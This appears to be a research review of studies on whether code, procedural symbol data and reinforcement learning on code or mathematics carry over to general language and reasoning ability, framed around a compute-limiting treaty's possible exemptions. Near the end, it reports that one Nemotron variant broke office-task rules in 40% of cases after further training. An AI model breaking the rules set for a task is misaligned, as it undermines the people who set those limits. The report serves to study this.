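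The benefit was smaller for factual knowledge. The best schedule, the equal mixture followed by text, beat text-only training by 4.1%. The published figures for the code-first model conflict. In one comparison it did about as well as the text-only model, while another implies that it did about 14% worse. Neither comparison shows a gain in knowledge from training on code first, as one would expect of a model trained on less than half as much text.

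Aryabumi and colleagues also gave the models 200 open-ended English prompts and asked another language model to choose the better answer. Both the code-first model and the equal mixture beat the text-only model, winning 6.6 percentage points more often than they lost. This suggests the gains extend beyond multiple-choice tests, although the judge was a language model.

Petty and colleagues give the clearest picture of where code helps and where it hurts. They trained small models, with 374 million parameters, and repeated each run from five random starting points so that luck would matter less. In one test, the model had to translate a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical expression:

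```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)
```

The hard cases combined familiar phrases in ways that the model hadn't seen. Accuracy on these cases rose with the share of code in both designs. The best-fit line in the additive design implies a gain of about eight percentage points for a model trained on 50% code. Multiple-choice arithmetic improved too, especially with longer numbers, but in the substitutive design accuracy peaked when code made up 40–50% of the data.

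But the models became less accurate at turning active English sentences into passive ones, and their general knowledge and ability to understand hints declined. In one question about hints, the model had to decide whether a speaker means yes or no when asked "But aren't you afraid?" and replying that sharks never attack anybody. These losses also appeared in the additive design, where every model was trained on the same amount of English. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of English weakens the tendencies a model needs for language, even if the amount of English stays the same.

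This bears on Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that learn how people think and what persuades them. Working out what somebody means by a remark about sharks is a small example of that skill, and training on code made models worse at it. The models improved at arithmetic and formal structure, which matter more for the other worry, that AI will automate AI research.

Petty and colleagues also looked at the whole benchmark except tasks about code. For multiple-choice questions in the substitutive design, code didn't significantly change the average effect. It did make the effects more varied (p = 0.0002) and raise their upper quartile (p = 0.006), so the tasks that benefited did so by more than chance would explain. They call this an overall improvement, but it would be more accurate to say that the effects became more uneven.

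### Which part of the code matters

Petty and colleagues left the comments in their code, and they speculate that models may benefit partly from seeing a program next to an English description of it. If so, stripping out the English would remove much of the benefit, and a treaty could permit stripped code with less concern.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 instructions with answers, using English tasks, programming tasks or a mixture. They then altered the code in the programming answers and repeated the process, for a total of 3,331 runs.

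The study began by comparing four versions of each model: the original and versions fine-tuned on English, on code and on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions trained on code came first on 64% of language tasks and on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. If all four versions were equally good, one of those two would come first half the time, so the results are fairly weak evidence that code helped with language tasks and much stronger evidence that it helped with mathematics.

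Some alterations changed the parts of the code that carry meaning for a human reader. For example, the researchers deleted comments, replaced variable names with labels such as `var_1`, or swapped Python's keywords for nonsense words. Others changed the program's layout or form, for instance by removing all spaces and line breaks. Nearly every alteration reduced performance, but the structural changes did more damage, especially in mathematics and programming.

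The researchers also had a language model add absurd comments to the code about things like astrology and cooking. Training on code with misleading material like this often worked about as well as training on the original. For tasks other than writing code, training on programs rewritten as flowcharts or as pseudocode, an informal outline that keeps the loops and conditions, often worked as well as training on real code or better. Programs rewritten as numbered steps in plain English generally worked worst.

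So the benefit seems to come mostly from the structure of the code, and deleting comments and renaming variables would preserve most of that benefit. The category of structural changes is somewhat mixed, because it also includes the pseudocode and flowcharts that did well. Removing spaces from Python also breaks the program, so it destroys meaning as well as layout.

A bigger problem with applying this to a treaty is that all of these models had already been pretrained on enormous amounts of text before Waheed and colleagues began. Such a model may have learned in pretraining what a sorting program does, and need only a hint of its structure to recognise one. A model never trained on English would have to learn everything from the altered files. Deciding between the two explanations would require pretraining two models from scratch, one on ordinary code and one on stripped code.

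*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) offers an explanation based on punctuation for why small models trained on 65% code readily write tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Braces, quotation marks and colons are common in code and rare in prose, so the model already assigns them a high probability. Its training data also contains billions of examples in which every bracket is closed.

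Petty and colleagues tested the same suspicion on their logical expressions by checking whether the brackets matched. Training on more code made the answers more accurate, but in general it didn't make matching brackets more common. The models instead got better at identifying who did what to whom. Petty and colleagues had fine-tuned all the models on the notation before testing them, which may explain why code didn't help further with the brackets. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the models learned something more abstract.

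The quality of the code also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues found that models trained with a private collection of synthetic Python problems scored 9% higher on English reasoning than models trained with code from the web. In VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, Viraat Aryabumi explained that they created Python solutions from problem statements and formally verified the results. Files like these could be almost free of English. But if a language model writes the solutions, that model has probably learned from human text, and an inspector couldn't tell this from the files alone.

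### Why the results disagree

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, report that more code in the training data raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others, and that the direction sometimes differs between a smaller model and a larger one. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In the larger models, as the share of code rose, scores fell for physical common sense and increased for reasoning about social situations (a correlation of 0.51). On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between scores and the share of code was 0.12 in the smaller models and −0.68 in the larger ones.

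They suggest, plausibly, that code contains few descriptions of the physical world. But their design can't isolate the effect of code. For every 10 percentage points of code they added, they also added 10 points of curated material, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, and removed 20 points of web text. A benchmark's correlation with code is therefore the same as its correlation with curated material. Better social reasoning could come from more code, more curated material or less web text.

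The correlations are also noisy. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The 0.51 correlation doesn't pass, and the apparent reversal is between a correlation close to zero and one that barely passes. Every mixture had at least 25% code, so the study can't show what happens when a developer adds code to training data that had none.

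The other disagreements have fairly ordinary explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing half the text with code was harmless on average, whereas Petty and colleagues found losses on some language tasks at similar shares of code. Both could be true, since an average over 19 tasks can hide a loss on two or three. Aryabumi and colleagues got their largest gains on reasoning when the model finished its training on text, whereas Petty and colleagues mixed code and text throughout. Studies that test arithmetic or tracking the contents of boxes will also show more benefit from code than studies that test trivia.

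Model size may matter most for a treaty, and it is where the evidence is thinnest. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a rough figure for the largest relevant run in each study that trained its models from scratch:

| Study | Largest model | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Effect of more code on the amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | 42 billion | 7×10²⁰ | Roughly none, though other things differ |
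| Muennighoff and colleagues | 4.2 billion | 84 billion | 2×10²¹ | Less text |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 400 billion | 7×10²¹ | Less text |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 264 billion | 6×10²⁰ | Less text in one design, none in the other |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 billion | 52–210 billion | 0.3–1.3×10²¹ | Less web text, more curated text |

(Fan and colleagues state that the larger model read 52 billion tokens, but their training settings imply about 210 billion.)

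All of these runs are below 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues wouldn't require a report. An exemption would matter most above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 150 times the largest run in the table. Aryabumi and colleagues saw the same pattern at both of their model sizes. According to VentureBeat, they believe it should hold for larger models but couldn't test this because of the cost. The Llama 2 results on tracking objects in boxes are weak evidence that bigger models gain more, since the improvement was minor at 7 billion parameters and clear at 13 billion and 70 billion. None of these experiments included reinforcement learning on code, which developers now use on top of pretraining.

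### Models trained on code alone

Nearly all the models in these studies were also trained on a lot of ordinary text. Even Petty and colleagues' most code-heavy mixture, which was 90% code, contained 13.2 billion tokens of ordinary text. The experiments therefore measure what code adds to training on language, whereas a data test would exempt models trained on code and no ordinary text.

In one experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The 100% model was trained on code without a separate text collection. Performance on programming tasks rose steadily with the share of code, while reasoning in English and factual knowledge were best within a limited range of code shares. Petty and colleagues, who compare these results with their own, put the start of the decline on language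 tasks at 25% code, far below the code-only model's share.

However, a model that scores low on an English test may still be able to reason. A mathematician who spoke only Mandarin would fail an algebra exam written in Finnish. Petty and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on their code-heavy mixtures may have seen too little text to understand the question. To find out what a code-only model can do, researchers would have to test it in code or teach it some English first.

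The code-first schedule comes close to the second approach. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text was better at English reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. It would probably have been worse if the code had taught it only Python's grammar, so it evidently learned something else from code that was useful once it could read the questions.

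A code-only model could therefore be poor at English and still be a valuable starting point for a general model. If a treaty exempted the code stage, a developer could do half the training under the exemption and add the text afterwards. The second run would clearly fail a data test, but unless inspectors also counted the computation from the first, that part of the training would remain exempt.

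But the "code-only" data here still contained English. In the first half of the code-first schedule, 20% of the data, or 40 billion tokens, was markup such as HTML and Markdown, and a good part of that was presumably prose. Comments may have added almost 30 billion more tokens, if they made up the same 18% of the remaining files that Kocetkov and colleagues measured in Python. The text-only models in the comparison by Ma and colleagues were trained on only about 26.5 billion tokens in total.

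The code-first result may have occurred because the model learned to reason from the structure of programs, or because it learned a fair amount of English from the code and needed less text later. The fine-tuning experiments by Waheed and colleagues support the first explanation, but their models had already been trained on English. Training a model on symbols that contain no words would test that explanation more cleanly.

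## What models learn from symbols that contain no words

Procedural data are sequences of symbols that a simple algorithm generates, such as strings of balanced brackets. Unlike code, they contain no comments or variable names, so if a model learns English faster after training on them, English in the data can't be the reason.

In most of the experiments, researchers generate the symbols, train a new model to predict them, and then train the same model on ordinary text. They compare it with a model trained only on the text. They call the extra stage pre-pretraining because it comes before pretraining.

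*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee with showing in 2020 that training on strings from simple grammars can help prepare a model for language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky compared several kinds of grammar in 2023 and found that the most helpful ones allowed brackets to cross.

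### Brackets before English

Suppose a generator has round and square brackets and tosses a coin at each step. Heads opens a new bracket of either kind, and tails closes whichever open bracket is the most recent. The tosses heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails could produce this string:

```
( [ ] [ ] )
```

After the first four symbols, `( [ ] [`, a model can't predict whether the next toss will be heads or tails. But if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it has to be square. To predict this, the model has to skip the completed pair and find the last bracket still open. English sentences require similar matching. In "The keys that the man lost are on the table", the verb "lost" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys", so the phrase about the man sits inside the one about the keys like an inner pair of brackets.

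Hu and colleagues used 64 kinds of bracket. In one dataset the pairs were always nested, and in another they could cross, as in `([{])}`. A third contained strings that repeat themselves, such as `123123`. The researchers trained each model, which had 160 million parameters, on one of these datasets and then on about 665 million tokens of web text.

Training first on either kind of multi-type bracket string made the models better at predicting English, and crossing brackets worked best. The repeated strings didn't help, and random strings were worse than no first stage, so the benefit doesn't come from just any warm-up. The brackets even beat a first stage of the same length on ordinary English.

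A model might have learned only simple statistics from the brackets, such as which symbols tend to follow each other. To test this, Hu and colleagues generated imitation data that matched the real strings in the frequency of single symbols, pairs or triples, but broke the rule that every bracket must close. All the imitations worked less well than the real strings, though the closer imitations worked better than the others.

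They suggest that crossing brackets work best because they have a layered structure, like language, and are also relatively easy for a transformer to learn. (The transformer is the design behind most current language models.) With nested brackets of many kinds, the model has to keep track of the order in which they opened. If they can cross, it only needs a separate tally for each kind:

depth(i) = opening brackets up to position i − closing brackets up to position i

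A string is valid if no tally ever falls below zero and all of them end at zero.

In the largest run, a model with one billion parameters trained on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to predict English as well as the comparison model did after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Hu and colleagues calculated that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. The model was also better at grammar, which they tested with pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

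### Lists, grids and logic

Brackets are one of many possible sources. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tried about ten, most of them simple operations on lists. In one task the model sees `3 1 2` and has to continue with `1 2 3`. In others it removes duplicates from a list or merges two lists.

The researchers first gave very small models tests that involved no language. In one, the model read 30 markers, each with a value attached, and then had to recall the value of one of them. Models trained only on this task got 11% right, while models trained on nested brackets first got 98%. The gain disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of symbols in the best procedural data.

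However, training first on the same brackets reduced accuracy at adding numbers written backwards from 76% to 36%. Training first on a simulated row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule raised it to 91%. Training on symbols first therefore seems to teach particular skills, which can get in the way of other tasks.

Models with 124 million parameters that first trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss (the average surprise per token). They needed 67% of the usual documented Python code and, after a longer first stage of 10.4 million tokens, 86% of the usual school-style mathematics problems. When Jiang and colleagues kept all the usual data, adding procedural data equal to 0.1–0.3% of it also clearly improved the models.

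With 1.3 billion parameters, the models needed 66% of the text and 75% of the code, so the savings shrank from 45% to 34% for text and from 33% to 25% for code. The first stage grew to 82 million tokens, about 1% of the data. The amounts of text and code also changed, so model size may not be the reason the savings shrank.

Lee and colleagues used a richer generator, in which each cell of a 12-by-12 grid has one of ten states. A small neural network with random settings determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Every sequence shows a grid changing under a new rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the steps it has already seen.

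The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 million tokens of grids, then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its perplexity was 6% lower than that of a model trained without the grids. It also reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, which would mean about 61 billion tokens of web text instead of 98 billion.

Training first on the grids also beat training first on real text, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues call this their most surprising result, but the text stage was a weak baseline. When both first stages were the same length, the model that started with text reached almost exactly the same final perplexity on web text as one that had no first stage.

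The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. After fine-tuning, models with 1.6 billion parameters that had been trained on the grids solved 4.4% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 3.8% for models that had not. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the models trained on the grids solved 36.5% when allowed four attempts, compared with 25.9% for the others, but they did no better when allowed only one.

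Logical proofs are the procedural data closest to the notations a treaty would have to classify. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 rules of inference and wrote software that builds derivations from them. A typical derivation starts from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F", and concludes "Q or P", all in symbols. The model receives the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far, and has to write the next step.

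A model with 254 million parameters trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, then on roughly 100 billion tokens of text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 simple tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension, with 36 billion fewer text tokens than a model trained on text alone. At the end of training, it scored 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the text-only model.

That is a big difference, but the choice of tasks favours the logic model. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the text-only model mastered. They also ran the full training only once per method, so some of the gap may be luck. The logic model's perplexity, which doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, was only 1% better.

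They also tried brackets and list operations, which scored 80.3% and 76.8%. These scores may understate what the methods can do, because each used about 2.5 billion tokens, far more than the amounts that worked well in the earlier studies. Hu and colleagues found that 30 million tokens of crossing brackets worked best for a model of similar size, and that using more made the later English worse.

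### Which parts of the model carry the benefit

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the result at each position separately. Each attention layer contains several heads, which can draw on different earlier tokens. Researchers can find out which parts matter by resetting or removing some of them after the first stage, or by moving them into a new model.

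Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the model to random values before training it on text. Resetting the attention layers hurt results most, on both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward layers made results on web text slightly worse, perhaps because those layers had specialised in grids.

They also looked for induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. If a sequence contains A followed by B and A then appears again, an induction head uses the earlier B to help the model predict that B will come next. Models trained on grids had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models. This shows that a model can form induction heads without seeing any language, but it doesn't show that they cause the later improvement. Models also form them from ordinary text.

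Jiang and colleagues transferred only one kind of layer at a time, and their results conflict with those from the grids. The attention layers provided most of the benefit for Java code without documentation, while the feed-forward layers provided most of it for English. With only the feed-forward layers transferred, a model needed 42% of the usual amount of web text, compared with 55% when the whole model was transferred. The two studies used different symbols and models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

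In the researchers' small models, most of the benefit seems to come from a few heads. Moving just the three of the eight heads that concentrated on the fewest tokens into a new model worked as well as moving all eight, and sometimes better. Moving the three least focused heads didn't help. Forcing a new model's heads to be just as focused didn't help much either, so the original heads must have learned which tokens to focus on.

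They also combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates with the feed-forward layers of one trained on the row of cells. After further training on each of four tasks, the combined model averaged 89%, compared with 57% for models that had no first stage of training.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on brackets still uses what it learned from them after it learns English. Before training the model on English, they identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After that training, they disabled the other half. The model did considerably better than when they disabled half the heads at random, though not as well as the intact model. This is the most direct evidence that models reuse attention heads for English that they first used for brackets.

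The first stage appears to do more than leave the parameters at a convenient scale for further training. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the parameters within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. Lee and colleagues tried starting values designed to imitate a trained model's attention, and perplexity barely improved, from 17.83 to 17.81. Training first on the grids reduced it to 16.32.

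Cheng and colleagues found that the logic model's internal activity varied in fewer independent directions, which suggests a more compact organisation. They could delete about a third of its parameters before its accuracy fell to that of the intact text-only model, partly because it had started ten points ahead. But it also lost a smaller share of its accuracy when they deleted 40% of the parameters (14%, compared with 25% for the text-only model).

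### How large the effect might be at the scale of a treaty

The largest run in each study gives the following picture:

| Study | First stage | Parameters | Text afterwards | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 30 million tokens of brackets | 1 billion | Up to 1.6 billion tokens | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | 82 million tokens of merged lists | 1.3 billion | Up to 6.6 billion tokens | Same loss with 34% less text |
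| Lee and colleagues | 164 million tokens of grids | 3 billion | 98 billion tokens | Same perplexity with about 38% fewer tokens |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.5 billion tokens of logic | 254 million | About 100 billion tokens | 1% lower perplexity |

The benefit hasn't obviously disappeared as models have grown, but the last row is a reason for caution. The logic model was trained on about 400 tokens of text per parameter, and the grid model on about 33. A small model trained on that much text for its size may eventually learn most of what the symbols would have taught it. But progress is slow late in training, and even a 1% improvement in perplexity can take a lot of extra text.

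A developer could also mix the symbols into the text. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) added logic, planning and equation problems to half a billion tokens of text. Their models, all below 100 million parameters, got better at a set of reasoning tasks and slightly better at predicting text. The best mixture was about one-third symbolic. But these models trained on more tokens than the text-only ones, and some of the problems contain English, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of symbols without words.

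By the usual rule of thumb, the largest of these runs took about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP. Like the code experiments, it was too small for the draft treaty to require a report. The first stage alone took about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer who wanted this head start wouldn't need an exemption for it, because training on the symbols takes almost no compute and the treaty would cover the text stage anyway.

The speed-up of 1.6 times matters more for its effect on the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If it still held at that scale, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that matches an ordinary one trained with 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters' buffer for better algorithms would have to cover this gain too.

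An exemption for procedural data would matter more if a very long run on symbols could replace most of the later training on text. There is little sign of this so far. Hu and colleagues found that training on too many brackets did harm, and Jiang and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer first stages. With the grids, the improvement levelled off when cells had ten or fifteen possible states, but was still growing when they had two. Aryabumi and colleagues got more promising results by training on code first, but that code contained a lot of English.

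### What happens if the model never sees language

Nearly all the gains on English appeared after the models had trained on English. A model trained only on brackets can't answer a question in English, because its training data contains no words. It also hasn't learned what people want or find convincing, which is the knowledge that concerned Kumar and Garrabrant.

Lee and colleagues took a model trained only on grids and tested it on text. They replaced each distinct token in a passage with a symbol from the grid vocabulary and measured how well the model predicted the sequence. Early in training, its predictions of the disguised text improved a little, but with more training its performance on the two tasks diverged. The symbols had no meaning, so the model was probably using patterns such as repetition, which is far from understanding a sentence. The result is some evidence that grids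 and English share structure.

The memory and arithmetic tests by Jiang and colleagues are more relevant to a model trained only on formal symbols, because neither stage of training included any language. They show that training on one kind of symbol can make it much easier to learn a task with another. A model exempt from a moratorium could therefore get better at formal work in general without learning any English. But the models tested had only a few layers, and the researchers trained them separately on each new task. The tests therefore don't show whether a much larger model, trained on many kinds of symbols, could solve unfamiliar formal problems without further training.

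## What reinforcement learning on code and mathematics adds

The models in the experiments described so far learned by predicting existing symbols, produced by either a programmer or an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a problem.

In mathematics and programming, software can test whether a model's attempt succeeded. An answer checker compares the model's final answer with the known one, or a test suite runs the model's code and checks the results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these outcomes to reward the model, and it is now a standard stage in training models to reason.

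### How a checker trains a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as

r = V(x, y)

Here x is the problem, y is everything the model writes in response, and V is the checker. The reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward.

A common method compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, for an average reward of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these weights. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem,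 so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

The checker tests only the result, but the model usually writes out its reasoning first, in English or another natural language. This reasoning can run to thousands of words, so most of the text that the reward reinforces is prose, even though the reward contains no words.

### From code to mathematics

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on bug fixes from GitHub. The model read a description of a bug and the relevant files, reasoned, and proposed a change to the code. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the change that the human developers had accepted. The scoring did not involve running the code, so a correct fix that looked different from the human one could score badly.

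Wei and colleagues then tested the model on other tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Llama model on written solutions to similar bugs, mixed with general coding and dialogue data. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
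| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge and language | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The gain in mathematics is 10.5 points with strict marking but only 2.8 with lenient marking, because the original model often had the right answer but wrote it in the wrong form. General knowledge barely changed. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model acquired general reasoning skills, but the evidence for this is much stronger for reading code than for tasks less related to code.

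This run would probably fail a data test, because people had described the bugs in ordinary English. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a model sets its own programming problems and then solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. If the program sorts a list and doubles every number, and the output is `[2, 6]`, the model could answer that the input was `[3, 1]`. Python checks the answer by running the program, so `[1, 3]` would also be correct.

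The model earns rewards both for solving problems and for setting good ones. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for setting that problem, except that problems it always or never solves earn nothing. A problem that it solves one time in eight therefore earns 0.875. This pushes the model to set problems that it can solve only occasionally. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program, a function that returns its input unchanged.

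The models were tested on six sets of mathematics problems that the training hadn't included. The average score of a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 27.5% to 38.4%. The average for a version specialised in code rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, and the average for a larger code version, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 20.2% to 43.0%.

Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained on human-written programming problems. That comparison overstates their method's advantage, because four of the six models started from Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0% and so had less room to improve. The two that started from the code version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. A fair comparison is about 15 points against about 4, which is still a big difference.

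Ordinary instruction tuning had already brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 37.0%, almost the level it reached by training on puzzles it generated itself. "Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning, since all of these models had been pretrained on text.

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. Training only on reasoning about code raised the average mathematics score by up to 5.33 points.

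### How far the gains carry

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to tasks other than programming, which is fairly close to mathematics. They evaluated more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved elsewhere. The training method was a better predictor of whether gains carried over than the model's size or family. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost them.

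The researchers then ran a controlled comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, using the same mathematics problems for both. The model imitated a larger model's correct solutions during fine-tuning, whereas during reinforcement learning it wrote its own solutions and a checker marked the answers.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
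|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues suggest that this training does less damage because it changes the model less. They compared the model's word choices before and after training and found that logical words such as "But" and "So" shifted most, which means the formal rewards had mainly changed how the model argues in English.

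Some of these jumps probably overstate how much the model improved. Planning scores rose by more than 50 points with both methods, which suggests that the original model often failed to answer in a format the test accepted. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a clearer example. A model trained to produce mathematical counterexamples went from 13% to 55% on a standard mathematics test after learning to imitate examples, then to 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to the answer format, which the model learned in the imitation stage.

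In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, whereas Gemma was already tuned to follow instructions, so Gemma may have had less room to improve and more existing skills that the training could damage.

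*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative results. It compares 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the kinds of task each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. One of the 18, the 7-billion-parameter code model from *Absolute Zero*, gained 30.12 points on its own kind of task and lost 23.31 on the rest.

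Zhao and colleagues reported that this model gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Both results can be true, because the tests in *Breaking Barriers* also covered law, finance and medicine, and the average gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions. Heavy losses on a few large benchmarks could therefore hide a gain in mathematics.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues also trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in programming or in subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on either mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but not in law or medicine. Training on the knowledge problems improved performance in both mathematics and programming.

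Training gains don't transfer reliably even between mathematics and programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming. Training on code helped an instruction-tuned model with most other tasks, but it made the output of a model that had only been pretrained so rigid that the tests sometimes couldn't extract its answers.

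Results from larger models are still sparse. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an Nvidia model that has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. They trained it separately on five datasets from their employer, Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the results. Training on the software tasks raised its score on one set of programming problems from 86.9% to 92.1%, but not on an older set (73.3% before, 72.8% after). They tested this version only on programming, so the results don't show whether such training helps with anything else at that scale.

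A second version, trained to answer questions about PDF documents, completed 8.0 percentage points more of the office tasks that required unfamiliar software tools. It also broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of cases, up from 34.7%, whereas the version trained on tool use broke rules less often than before. The ability to complete tasks can therefore carry over to a new setting without a matching tendency to follow the rules, which suggests that a model's last dataset is a poor guide to its behaviour.

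### New ability or old ability

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might make the model more consistent at things it could already do. The usual way to tell these apart is to give the original model many more attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

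A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the chance per try to 60%, the model appears to have learned something new, although the original model could already find the solution.

Yue and colleagues applied this measure to models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell.

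With that many attempts, a model can get a numerical answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model solved 25 problems and produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results either, because code has to pass a series of tests.

The pattern of transfer between subjects also suggests that models had the ability before reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improve at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but mostly need direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which are rarer in pretraining data. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that a 4-billion-parameter model improved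 at mathematics whichever of four subjects it was trained on, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic and puzzles.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat, with a second model scoring the answers, improved a model's mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The model can't have learned much algebra from chat requests.

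The results also depend heavily on the starting model. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, its average mathematics score rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. Another group trained the same model directly on mathematics and reached 7.2%. Both scores are far below Qwen's 38–39%, which suggests that the method itself did not supply the ability.

*Composition-RL* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It combines existing problems into new ones and reports higher pass@k for models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. It presents this as evidence that the models can solve a wider range of problems. But it allowed at most 32 attempts, and the original models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed more than that to catch up.

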